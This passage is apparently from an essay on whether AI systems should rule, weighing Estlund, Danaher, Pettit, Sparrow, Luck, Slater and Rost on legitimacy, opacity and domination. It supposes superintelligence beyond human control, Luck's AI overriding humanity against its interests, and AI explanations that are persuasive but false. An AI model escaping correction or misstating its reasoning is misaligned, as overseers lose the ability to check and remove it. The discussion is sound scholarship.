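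Forethought's interview with Adelstein raised the opposite possibility, that we should "tie ourselves to the mast". In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A society might likewise give up the power to remove its AI because it expected to misuse that power. Adelstein's own objection to vetoes gives a reason to expect this. If people reject good advice mainly when it is unwelcome, they may also remove a good AI for telling them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. But Odysseus knew which song he had to resist and when the danger would be over. A society that bound itself permanently would have no way to tell whether its AI had failed or was telling an unwelcome truth, and could not remove the AI if it had failed.

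Another reason to keep human institutions is that AIs might choose to hand power back, a possibility taken seriously in an argument from August 2026. Its author expects AIs that share human values to postpone large, irreversible projects until they understand those values better. Even someone who trusts the AI completely and would never use a right of removal therefore has a reason to keep human institutions, and someone who distrusts it has more.

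By late 2026, some political and business leaders were defending human control as a principle. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The same article quotes AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

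On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said these could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. They did not think good values were enough, because an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" even if it were perfectly aligned.

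Keeping control could mean a veto over everything the AI does, which would make a very accurate AI's decisions worse, or the power to dismiss it, which would do so much less. Altman and Brockman's limits would help with either, since people can review and replace a system more easily if it is not too far ahead of them. Adelstein's conditions would make both harder, because he would hand over most decisions only to AIs immensely superior to humans. Such an AI would have the strongest claim to be the best judge, but people would have the least chance of noticing that it had failed or of removing it.

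## Whether decisions nobody can follow can be legitimate

Even if an AI decider were accurate and could be removed, a society could still be unable to tell citizens why they are obliged to obey the AI's orders. Premise 6, that whoever decides best should decide, would be a reason if it were true.

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, distinguishes two things a government needs, authority and legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to create duties by giving commands. Legitimacy is the moral permission to issue and enforce those commands, and it depends on the process that produced them. For example, a government lacks authority over a tax if its tax law gives nobody a duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately if it jails people for not paying when doing so would be wrong.

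### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three tenets:

1. There are true standards for judging political decisions, whatever procedure produced them.
2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
3. Their better knowledge justifies their having authority over everyone else.

He grants the first two tenets. He uses "truth" only in the sense that if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. The second tenet does not imply that anyone is infallible, and it is compatible with equal respect, since upbringing and education can give people of equal worth unequal judgment.

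Estlund rejects the third tenet, which is close to premise 6. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

Estlund proposes that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. People who think their own race should rule do not hold a qualified view, so their objections do not count. But a view can be qualified and mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund argues, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Someone with a qualified view will doubt the wisdom of any citizens proposed as rulers. Estlund put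 this problem as "Who will know the knowers?" in an earlier paper, *Making truth safe for democracy*.

People could also reasonably doubt that majority rule is the best arrangement. Estlund answers that democracy must meet the same requirement but has less to justify. Majority rule subjects whoever is in the minority on a given decision to the majority, whereas epistocracy formally and permanently subjects some people to certain others. He does not defend democracy on fairness alone, because tossing a coin would be just as fair. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should respect even a mistaken verdict, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. Democracy likewise has to be better than chance but need not be the most accurate procedure available.

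This objection is weaker on questions where the AI's answers can be checked against results. If a system has made 30,000 correct flood forecasts, people have little reason to doubt its next one. On questions that can't be checked this way, such as how to divide money between pensioners and schoolchildren, reasonable people will go on doubting that the AI knows best. *Authority and Expertise* adds that citizens of a diverse society may have reason to follow different experts, so that no expert has general authority over them all.

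Jason Brennan, who supports epistocracy, accepts that expertise does not entitle anyone to power. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him as saying that a nutritionist may not force a diet on him, however good it would be for him. He bases his case instead on an "anti-authority tenet", which fits his view that citizens have a right to a competent electorate. On that view, incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others. But disqualifying incompetent voters does not by itself justify appointing an AI, because a society could instead educate them or let a smaller group of citizens decide.

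*Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019) raises a harder challenge to democracy, which Estlund himself defends. Adults normally have a right to make their own mistakes, but parents may overrule a young child who is about to make a serious one. If a gap in competence can justify that, perhaps a large enough gap could justify unequal political power, especially since bad political choices also hurt other people. Estlund thinks democrats have to answer this argument, and he does not claim that they can't.

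He also suggests that the gap alone is probably not enough. A competent adult does not lose the right to run their own life because someone more competent comes along. If the same holds in politics, evidence that people govern dangerously badly would weaken their claim to govern themselves, but building a cleverer AI would not.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Estlund's requirement implies that a government must justify its procedures with reasons that people can understand. In 2016 Danaher turned this into an argument about algorithms:

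1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Someone who thinks that only results matter will reject the first step. Danaher replies that this view could justify cruelty to witnesses if the cruelty made trials more accurate. But he also thinks that treating people respectfully cannot excuse a procedure that clearly leads to bad results. His conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because if both results and respectful treatment count, a large enough gain in accuracy might make up for some loss of comprehension. That may be why he says only that algocracy threatens legitimacy.

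Danaher separates opaque systems from hidden ones. A system is hidden if people do not know what data it collects or how officials use it. It is opaque if people could not follow its reasoning even with all the information about it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, describes an American case in which the system was hidden and may also have been opaque. In March 2025 the State Department announced that an AI tool would search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Within six weeks, the government had revoked about 1,400 visas without showing the students any evidence or explaining how it was using the tool. Officials could have ended that secrecy by publishing what they knew. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses "opacity" for both problems, but distinguishes opacity caused by trade secrets from opacity caused by complexity. A law could stop an AI decider's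 workings from being kept as trade secrets, but it could not remove the complexity that makes them hard to follow.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item on whichever shelf has room. Unrelated products sit side by side, and workers cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. They understand that the system is meant to save space and time, but no one could keep track of the details. He fears that government could gradually become just as hard to follow as it adopts useful systems one by one.

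Danaher argues that people must be able to criticise the factors a program uses, even if they can't follow every calculation. Knowing that it picks out likely tax evaders, for example, is not enough. He expects that people often can't criticise these factors, because companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning produces rules that no human wrote, and programs interact in ways that are hard to trace. If the programmers did understand the system, they would hold the power, which would be rule by experts again.

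Opacity also weakens whoever is formally in charge. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a government relying on outputs it cannot explain can only defer to the system when asked why it made a decision. The president who signs every recommendation unread could tell reporters only that the system had recommended it.

### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to resist by blocking or dismantling the systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technologies that supply their data are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. He also doubts that it would be right. Understaffed tax agencies miss patterns that a program would find, and public services suffer when tax goes uncollected. He cites Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, and that members of the majority may dislike automation because biased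 officials favour them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build prejudice into a system, but he concludes that fairness may sometimes count in favour of algorithms.

The alternative is to accept the systems but keep people involved, most obviously through human review. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed that people should be told when a system has targeted them, see the evidence and the logic, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge.

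Danaher sees two difficulties with reviewing an algorithm's decisions. People can't review reasoning they can't interpret, and a law that allowed only interpretable systems might sacrifice some accuracy. Where review is possible, most citizens and judges would need experts to tell them what the system had done, and would rarely have the confidence to challenge what the experts said. Review would then replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts, and Estlund's objection would apply again. Pamuk adds that officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire outside specialists, who often work for the company that built the system.

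Danaher admits that people already depend on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that we should escape if we can. His objection to relying on experts seems too strong for ordinary software. An engineer who tells a court why a program refused a claim influences the case but does not decide it, and the other side can hire a second engineer. If an AI were far more capable than any engineer, both engineers might have to ask the AI why it made its decision.

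Danaher considers three ways to empower citizens directly. One is to use drugs or implants that might improve people's reasoning, but modest improvements would only narrow the gaps between people, and still nobody could follow a system that draws on billions of pieces of data. Another is for citizens to record officials as officials record them, but recordings do not explain an algorithm's reasoning.

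Each citizen could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still control the data, that someone else would have to build the assistants, and that people might simply defer to them. He also notes that top players could be a handicap in chess teams that paired humans with computers, because they second-guessed the machine too often. Danaher thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. Some philosophers would count the assistant as part of its user's mind, but relying on it would not give the user that understanding, just as a person who relies on a calculator does not consciously understand the steps. Merging human brains with the algorithms might provide it, but he finds this fanciful and suspects that it could dissolve the separate individuals whose participation mattered.

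His best hope is to combine a law restricting government to systems that experts can understand with enhancement that makes enough citizens experts. He is not confident the enhancement would arrive in time.

### Whether an algorithm can fail in a duty to explain

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's account is too simple. Volkov's view is that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

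A minister who conceals the reasons for a decision breaks a duty to answer to parliament. A river gauge that triggers a flood alarm has no such duty, and nobody calls it illegitimate for giving no reasons. If an algorithm is more like the gauge, it wrongs no one by being hard to follow. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it.

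But the people who install the algorithm still have duties. A government that owes citizens an explanation of their tax bills still owes it after buying a program to calculate them, just as it would after hiring a clerk who refused to speak. This reply works well while people remain in charge, but less well after a complete handover, when no official may be left who could have decided otherwise.

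An AI's lack of duties might itself be a reason not to give it power. Being unable to be bound by a promise does not make someone a better trustee. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that states may not delegate certain decisions to any algorithm, however capable, because no algorithm can bear the accountability those decisions require. This objection would apply equally to an algorithm that everyone understood, so it supports Volkov's claim that opacity is not the root of the problem.

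The exemption also fits some AI deciders badly. Danaher was writing about data-mining programs, which people do not hold to duties such as keeping promises. But the morally reflective AIs that Adelstein wants in charge could presumably recognise that they owe people reasons. A defender of such an AI could not easily say both that it was virtuous enough to rule and that duties did not apply to it.

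### A correct benefit cut that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI cuts a woman's disability benefit from $900 to $700 a month. The law requires the benefit to match her needs, and $700 is the right amount. The system weighed thousands of details about her life, and nobody can say which of them mattered.

On Danaher's view, something is wrong even if the AI cuts a claimant's benefit to the right amount, because she knows what the system is for but cannot criticise the factors behind the cut. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who cannot understand a decision cannot meaningfully contest it, so the system loses the complaints that would reveal its faults. The AI made no mistake in her case, but she has no way of knowing that, and a neighbour whose benefit it had wrongly cut would get the same letter.

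Volkov's approach suggests asking which rights the opacity has violated and whether the state could protect them in another way. An independent panel could decide her claim afresh if she asked. Auditors could check whether the system treats similar people alike, and six months' notice would give her time to plan. If these measures together corrected errors as reliably as an explanation would, much of Danaher's complaint would disappear. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, but it also accepts "credible substitutes" for reasons.

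People already accept some decisions that come without reasons. A housing lottery has no reason for picking one family over another, and juries in England and the United States usually give none for their verdicts. But everyone can understand how a lottery works, and a defendant has heard the evidence and can guess what persuaded the jury. The benefit cut also differs from a lottery because it implies that the woman needs less help than before. She can reasonably want to know what the state believes about her and why.

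Pamuk would have officials mostly justify the system as a whole rather than explain the decision in the woman's case. An explanation describes what caused a decision, whereas a justification defends it by a moral, political or legal standard. Officials may be unable to justify one cut in terms that make sense to the claimant, but can still justify the system's goal, how well it achieves that goal, and who gains and loses from it. If parliament chose the goal and audits found that 99 cuts in 100 were correct, the woman would have a fairly good but incomplete answer.

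That answer depends on people having chosen the goal. If an AI decider also wrote the benefits law, only the AI could explain why benefits should match needs rather than, say, past earnings. So opacity is a much weaker objection to an AI that applies a law than to one that makes it.

The woman might have a different complaint, one that no explanation would resolve. Michael Livermore, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that automation can remove a caseworker's power to respond to what claimants tell them. He thinks that liberal government depends on officials who argue, delay and sometimes disobey, and that in an automated system "there is no one to persuade".

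### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are true

When Danaher wrote in 2016, even programmers often could not find out why their machine-learning programs had produced a result. A language model can now produce reasons for anything on request. If the woman asks why her benefit fell, she will get a clear and courteous letter. The letter weakens Danaher's second step only if it describes how the AI actually reached the decision. A persuasive but false letter may be worse than no letter, because without one she would have been suspicious enough to appeal.

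One common way to explain a decision is to tell people what would have changed it, such as "you would have kept $900 if you lived alone". Such an explanation can be true and useful, but as Pamuk notes, it does not show how the system reasoned, and its designer chooses which of many possible changes to mention. It can also give the state more power over people. Parents whose child the state has removed would have little choice but to move house if an algorithm suggested it, even if the suggestion made no sense to them.

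Another method trains a simpler model to imitate the complex one and then explains the simpler model. Pamuk warns that nothing guarantees a close enough match. If the two models agreed on 95 per cent of a million benefit claims, the explanations in the other 50,000 cases would be for decisions the complex model didn't make. Even where the models agreed, they might be using different information. If older people tend to live in certain districts, the complex model might be using a claimant's postcode and the simpler one her age.

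Examiners can test an explanation by changing the facts it cites. Suppose a letter tells a woman that the AI cut her benefit because she can walk further than before. Examiners can put her old walking distance back into the file and run the claim again. If the AI still cuts the benefit, the improvement was not necessary for the decision, and the letter is false or at least incomplete. Nobody can rerun a human official's decision this way, and officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. People might therefore learn more about an AI's reasons than about a caseworker's.

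A true explanation may also fail to persuade. The AI might have found that changes in people's shopping predict recovery, and cut the woman's benefit because she started buying heavier groceries. She could understand this and still reject it as a basis for a decision about her health. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that citizens cannot be expected to abide by an algorithm whose standards they may reasonably reject. If a government judged its letters by how many people accepted them, it would have a reason to give a plausible story about walking instead of the true explanation about shopping.

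The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's audits show that researchers can now find some causes of a model's choices that the model might not state, but other tests found that a model's written reasoning can be missing or invalid. The audits weaken Danaher's claim that machine learning keeps people from understanding decisions, but they fall well short of giving every claimant a letter she can trust.

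They also do not resolve his worry about experts, because few citizens could carry out such checks themselves. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* notes that technical disclosures may not help a court understand why a result occurred, and describes proposals to make agencies keep logs and traceable records of each decision. With those records, a judge could order a rerun of the woman's claim and read the result without understanding the model. If the AI decider also ran the courts, she would have to rely on it to check its own letter.

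## Objections that remain even if the AI is always right

Suppose an AI rules a country. Its goal is what is best for the people who live there, it always picks the best available option, and everyone knows both. Nobody can capture it or tamper with it. Its reasoning may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but nobody doubts its answers. No real system could earn that much confidence, but the thought experiment makes premises 1 to 5 true, so anyone who still objects to the AI's rule must be objecting to premise 6, that whoever decides best should decide.

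Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two kinds of objection to letting experts choose the values of AI systems. Instrumental objections concern consequences, such as expert rule increasing inequality. The other kind holds that expert rule would wrong people if it dominated them or imposed values on them, even if the consequences were good. A perfect AI should be able to answer nearly every instrumental objection.

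### Which objections a perfect AI escapes

The philosopher Sean Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. This is easy to see for several of them. Kogelmann objected that nobody can identify the people who ought to rule, but in this country everyone knows that the AI is the best judge. Landemore objected that a large group notices things a few experts miss, but this AI misses nothing that matters.

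One version of the demographic objection to epistocracy is that educated voters' biases may cancel out the benefits of their education. This objection fails against an unbiased AI. Another version is that epistocracy would help advantaged groups at everyone else's expense, but a benevolent AI would not allow that. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that both versions fail even against human rulers, because some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and the case against the others depends on questionable empirical assumptions.

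Estlund's requirement that rulers need a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view is harder to assess, because reasonable citizens can doubt that any particular group of people is wise, but here nobody doubts the AI. Mulligan thinks the requirement is too strong, since it would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government as well as epistocracy. But Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss still applies, because people can agree that the AI knows best without agreeing that it may give them orders.

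One practical objection also partly remains. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) points out that experts may have worse options than non-experts, in which case their greater expertise does not justify giving them authority. Suppose a town's residents would willingly save water in a drought if their own council asked, but not if a machine told them to. The council could rely on their cooperation, while the AI would have to choose between rationing and a shortage. Even though the AI would choose correctly, the town would be worse off than under a fairly good council. A perfect AI would presumably notice this and leave the matter to the council, so the objection limits how much the AI should decide but does not show that it should decide nothing.

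### A people's record of moral achievement

Donahue thinks that what he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection defeats every form of epistocracy, including rule by AI. The objection is that no epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, enough opportunity to build up "a record of meaningful moral achievement". He regards this as a new reason to value democracy.

One objection is that people ruled by a perfect AI do not achieve political reforms themselves. If such an AI abolished slavery on its first day in office, the country would have the same law as one where campaigners had spent decades persuading their neighbours until parliament acted. But its citizens could not say that they had ended slavery together, though they could still be brave or generous in their own lives. The objection holds even if the AI has no interests or social rank of its own, because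 it is about what the people have done.

The same example shows the objection's main weakness. The first country's achievement came only after decades in which it kept people enslaved. If an injustice harms 100,000 people and the public would take 20 years to end it, leaving the task to the public means 2 million person-years of harm. It is hard to believe that anyone should have to suffer that harm so that their fellow citizens can take credit for ending it. The objection is much more plausible when a mistake would do little harm or would mainly harm the people who made it, as when a country decides how to commemorate a war.

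A country that governs itself may also have more to be ashamed of than proud of, since majorities have often supported the persecution of minorities. A defender of the objection could answer that an achievement means little unless failure was possible. But the failure need not be catastrophic. A climber protected by a rope still climbs the mountain, unlike one hauled to the top by a guide. Similarly, an AI that let people govern and stepped in only to prevent atrocities would leave them most of their chances to achieve something.

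People can also achieve things together without making binding decisions. Under a perfect AI they could still raise money for earthquake victims or nurse one another through an epidemic. The generation that built the AI might even count building it as its greatest achievement, though later generations could not. People would therefore lose only some of their shared achievements, and that loss seems too small to justify leaving a serious injustice in place.

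### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends republicanism, a tradition that understands freedom as having no master. Under his definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other could make. Interference need not be domination; an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Domination can also occur without interference, as when a slave has a kind master who never interferes but could at any moment.

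Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He argues that citizens are free under a government only if it must justify itself to them and they can stop it when they are not convinced. A superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to stop it. Even if it always asked people what they wanted and listened to the answer, they would depend on its goodwill.

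The perfect AI makes that goodwill certain, which removes much of what is bad about domination in ordinary life. People normally need to contest decisions to correct mistakes and prevent abuses, and this AI commits neither. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence, as pets please their owners, and perhaps to live in fear that their luck will run out. Citizens ruled by a perfect AI would know that flattery was useless and that they had nothing to fear. Sparrow also relies on Pettit's "eyeball test", which is whether people can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Under a perfect AI, citizens would probably find this easier than they do now, because no boss or official would have the power to bully them.

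Sparrow, though, thinks the AI threatens people's freedom even if it only could interfere with them if it wanted to. He says human freedom would be safe only if the AI could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that the limits might make a mistaken idea of people's interests permanent. In the thought experiment, we can suppose that the limits work and the idea is correct.

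Even an AI that is always right might dominate people on Pettit's view, because he counts paternalism as domination. Suppose the AI bans cigarettes. Smokers accept that the ban is good for them but would rather have made the decision themselves. The AI is acting in their interests, but they have no control over what it does. Since everyone knows that the AI is right, this is the only kind of complaint left. It is much weaker than a slave's complaint, but it makes sense, since competent adults often object when others make good decisions for them without asking.

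Pettit's test concerns power and control, so an AI with no interests of its own could still dominate people, just as an unselfish master could. An AI with no will might escape the objection. A river that could flood a village at any time limits what the villagers can do, but it does not dominate them, because nobody decides when it floods. Sparrow raises a related doubt about whether a system with built-in limits on its desires would be an agent at all. But a system that weighs millions of people's interests against one another and issues orders seems much more like a ruler than a river.

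Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. An all-powerful, perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power. If that is domination, and people should not want to be dominated, they should hope that God does not exist. Many people, including some nonbelievers, would find that conclusion hard to accept. Luck avoids it by denying that people should want to be completely free.

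Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people develop technologies that gradually corrupt them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is clearly the better one to have. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with something being able to interfere when interference is right, which he calls being "optimally free". He finds some support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that children could not get adequate care if their parents had no power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.

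Luck's examples support an AI guardian better than an AI ruler. His AI intervenes only when people are about to commit an atrocity, whereas an AI decider would also make routine decisions, such as setting bus fares. The case for overruling people is also much stronger when they are about to harm others, as they are in his examples. Most parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and Luck accepts that adults differ from children in ways that matter here. He is not confident that a real friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

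The domination objection also depends on Pettit's view of freedom. *Digital Domination* notes that critics such as Carter think freedom depends on interference itself. On that view, people under a perfect AI might be freer than people in most democracies, since the AI would impose no pointless rules. Pettit once worried that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he describes. Luck takes this to hint that Pettit's intuitions differ from Sparrow's, although Pettit may have been speaking figuratively. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise what they are giving up.

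### Equality that people can recognise

Another political philosopher, Thomas Christiano, bases the authority of democracy on public equality. As Rost summarises it, institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Giving each person one vote does this clearly, because anyone can understand the rule and see whether officials follow it.

Suppose the perfect AI has 1,000 public flats to give to 5,000 families and weighs thousands of details about each. It treats them as equals and makes the best possible allocation, but a family that gets no flat sees only a refusal. Rost warns that when a ruler is far more capable than its subjects, they may be unable to tell whether it is treating them as equals, even if it is.

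In the thought experiment, people know that the AI never treats anyone unfairly. Whether this is enough depends on why equality has to be public. It is enough if the aim is only to spare people from wondering whether the state despises them. But if people should also be able to see their equal standing in how the state works, as they can at a polling station, certainty about a process they cannot follow is a poor substitute.

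A perfect AI does better on equality among citizens than any human ruler could, and the objection from equality is the one that an AI without interests or rank most clearly escapes. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* discusses the view that democracy is valuable because giving some people more power than others implies that they are wiser or worthier. Lechterman doubts that this view rules out an AI, which would not live among people as a member of society or demand privileges. An AI ruler would also leave all citizens equally without a vote.

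This reply is weaker if the AI is a conscious being with moral standing, as Adelstein expects many digital minds to be. One member of the country would then outrank all the others, and it would be harder to claim that nobody had been placed under a superior. A defender of AI rule may therefore have to choose between two attractive descriptions of the AI, as a wise being who understands justice or as an impersonal system that nobody has to regard as a superior.

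### Decisions that people have authorised

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a very similar ruler called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. He begins with Alexander Guerrero's proposal to choose groups of about 300 citizens by lottery and have each group make the laws in one policy area. Guerrero argues that these groups would follow public opinion more closely than elected politicians do and make better laws, partly because wealthy interests would have less to gain from influencing them. Slater points out that if only these things mattered, Landru would have an even better claim to rule. It learns what people want from surveys and social media, and it can change a policy as soon as opinion shifts. In his story, politicians start adopting Landru's proposals, and citizens eventually vote in a referendum to let it decide everything.

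According to Slater, Landru's rule lacks authorisation. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if they would have ordered the same furniture. If the employer had told the assistant to make such decisions, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, but the employer might still feel that something was missing. Slater explains this by the value of autonomy, which on the view he favours means being the author of one's own life and responsible for its shape. He thinks the same is true of a nation. Landru's lack of selfish interests does not answer the objection, because an assistant who acted without permission could also be unselfish.

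Slater does not say how much authorisation is enough. The possibilities range from citizens voting on every detail of every policy to voting every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He argues that people are autonomous over long periods, not just at one moment, so they need to vote regularly. They also need to know roughly what they are choosing and why, so at least some people must be able to understand the AI's reasons and explain them to the rest. Revel and Pénigaud recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country, a process that is still called an election but meets almost none of Slater's requirements.

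Suppose an AI that is always right puts its 20 most important proposals to a vote each year. Every rejection is then a mistake. If voters reject one proposal in 20, the country loses one good decision a year. If they never reject any, the country loses nothing, and the votes may still have a point even though they change no decisions, just as a surgeon should still ask a patient who is certain to agree. This comparison is persuasive for a few large choices, such as whether to join a union of states, but less so for the route of a bypass.

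A defender of Landru could say that the citizens did authorise its rule in the referendum, and that giving up power was an exercise of their autonomy. Slater's requirement of regular votes answers this well, especially since the next generation took no part in the referendum. His argument about group autonomy is weaker. He assumes that what is true of a person's autonomy is also true of a nation's, but admits that philosophers disagree about whether groups can really want or decide anything. A citizen who votes against a law and loses has not obviously authorised it, and in a country of 50 million people, even those who voted for the law had little part in writing it.

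Revel and Pénigaud argue that no survey method simply records preferences that already exist, which gives a different reason to think Landru could not replace its citizens. If people have not yet argued about whether a valley should become a national park or a new town, there may be no fact about what they want as a group for Landru to discover. An AI could be right about every question that already has an answer and still need people to settle some of the questions that don't.

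### Rost's six conditions for legitimate authority

Rost (April 2026) tests a more realistic ruler than the perfect AI. It is far more capable than any human institution and at least tries to do its job, but a constitution limits it to a particular task, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. He proposes six conditions and holds that an arrangement is inadequate if it fails any of them. His AI fails four of them structurally, meaning that the failures come from the gap in ability itself and would remain however people built the system.

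| Condition | What it requires | Result for a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It answers for its actions and people can penalise it | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix |
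| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | The rest of government can carry on if it fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost thinks institutional design could fix the failures of resilience and subsidiarity. Several AIs that checked one another would make the government more resilient, though it would then no longer be ruled by a single AI. Independent reviewers could protect subsidiarity by enforcing limits on what the AI may decide. Those limits would be difficult to enforce, because a successful AI's powers would tend to grow and most problems overlap with others.

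The European Union's experience shows how weak such limits can be. If national parliaments with at least a third of the allocated votes object that a draft law covers a matter that should be left to member states, the European Commission must review the draft but may keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission did not accept their objection but withdrew the draft, saying it lacked support among governments. Limits on a perfect AI would be even harder to maintain, since every new power it received would lead to better decisions, and the only reason left for refusing would be that communities value governing themselves.

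Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination would need new theory. On legitimacy, he distinguishes hidden systems from opaque ones, much as Danaher does. If researchers with better tools found that an AI's reasoning was hidden rather than opaque, he would no longer count the legitimacy failure as structural.

Rost also discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which is more favorable to AI. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. People then need to judge only its record, not its reasoning. A perfect AI easily meets this standard, because everyone knows that its record is flawless. A real superintelligence might not, because it could influence the measures people use to judge it. This part of Rost's objection is therefore partly about uncertainty, which the thought experiment removes.

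The non-domination objection remains because certainty that the AI is right does not give people any more control over it. People can reform an ordinary institution that dominates them by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials, but there is nothing in the institution to reform if the domination comes from the gap in ability between them and the AI. Rost argues that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds, and does not cover what it would mean to control a ruler whose mind was not comparable.

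Critics could say that Rost took his conditions from democratic theory and applied them to a ruler nobody can understand, so the ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while a secret risk-scoring program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the conditions are not biased against expertise itself, but it gives someone who thinks only results matter no reason to accept them.

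### Whether better results would make democracy obsolete

Lechterman worries, conversely, that leading theories of democracy offer too little reason to keep such an AI out of power. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form and learned to correct for the biases in it. It considers what citizens want but is not bound to obey them, and acts on its own judgment about justice and the common good.

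Many philosophers defend democracy as the system most likely to protect rights, keep the peace and make people prosperous. Lechterman argues that if an AI did all this better, and engineers had dealt with its biases and its vulnerability to hackers, these philosophers would have to regard handing over power as "a moral obligation". Philosophers who defend democracy as a form of social equality would not have to accept this obligation, but he doubts that they could explain what was wrong with rule by the AI. He concludes that anyone troubled by this result needs a better argument for democracy, not that people should give democracy up.

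The most promising argument Lechterman finds is close to Slater's. People might feel alienated from their society if its laws did not come from their own agency, even if the laws served them well. But he is unsure how much this alienation matters, and thinks many people would accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

Whether it is worth giving up self-government for better decisions depends on how badly people govern themselves. A country with famines and secret prisons would gain enormously from a perfect AI, and few of its citizens would regret losing their say over the budget. A peaceful and fairly just democracy would gain much less and lose at least as much self-government, so the remaining objections are strongest where people need the AI least.

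If it matters that a people achieves things together and authorises its most important laws, the best option will sometimes be to let people decide, even though they will decide less well. An AI that always chose the best option would therefore hand those decisions back. This would largely answer Donahue and Slater, but not Pettit. Pettit compares people in that position to a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. To satisfy Pettit, the AI would have to give up the power to take those decisions back, and it would then no longer be the country's AI decider.

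## AI officials and AI candidates so far

Politicians have given AI systems a ministerial title, an advisory place in a cabinet and the leading role in several election campaigns, but no government has anything like the flawless ruler of these thought experiments. Some of these systems are figureheads. They have a title or a campaign in their name, but they don't give advice, and people make the decisions.

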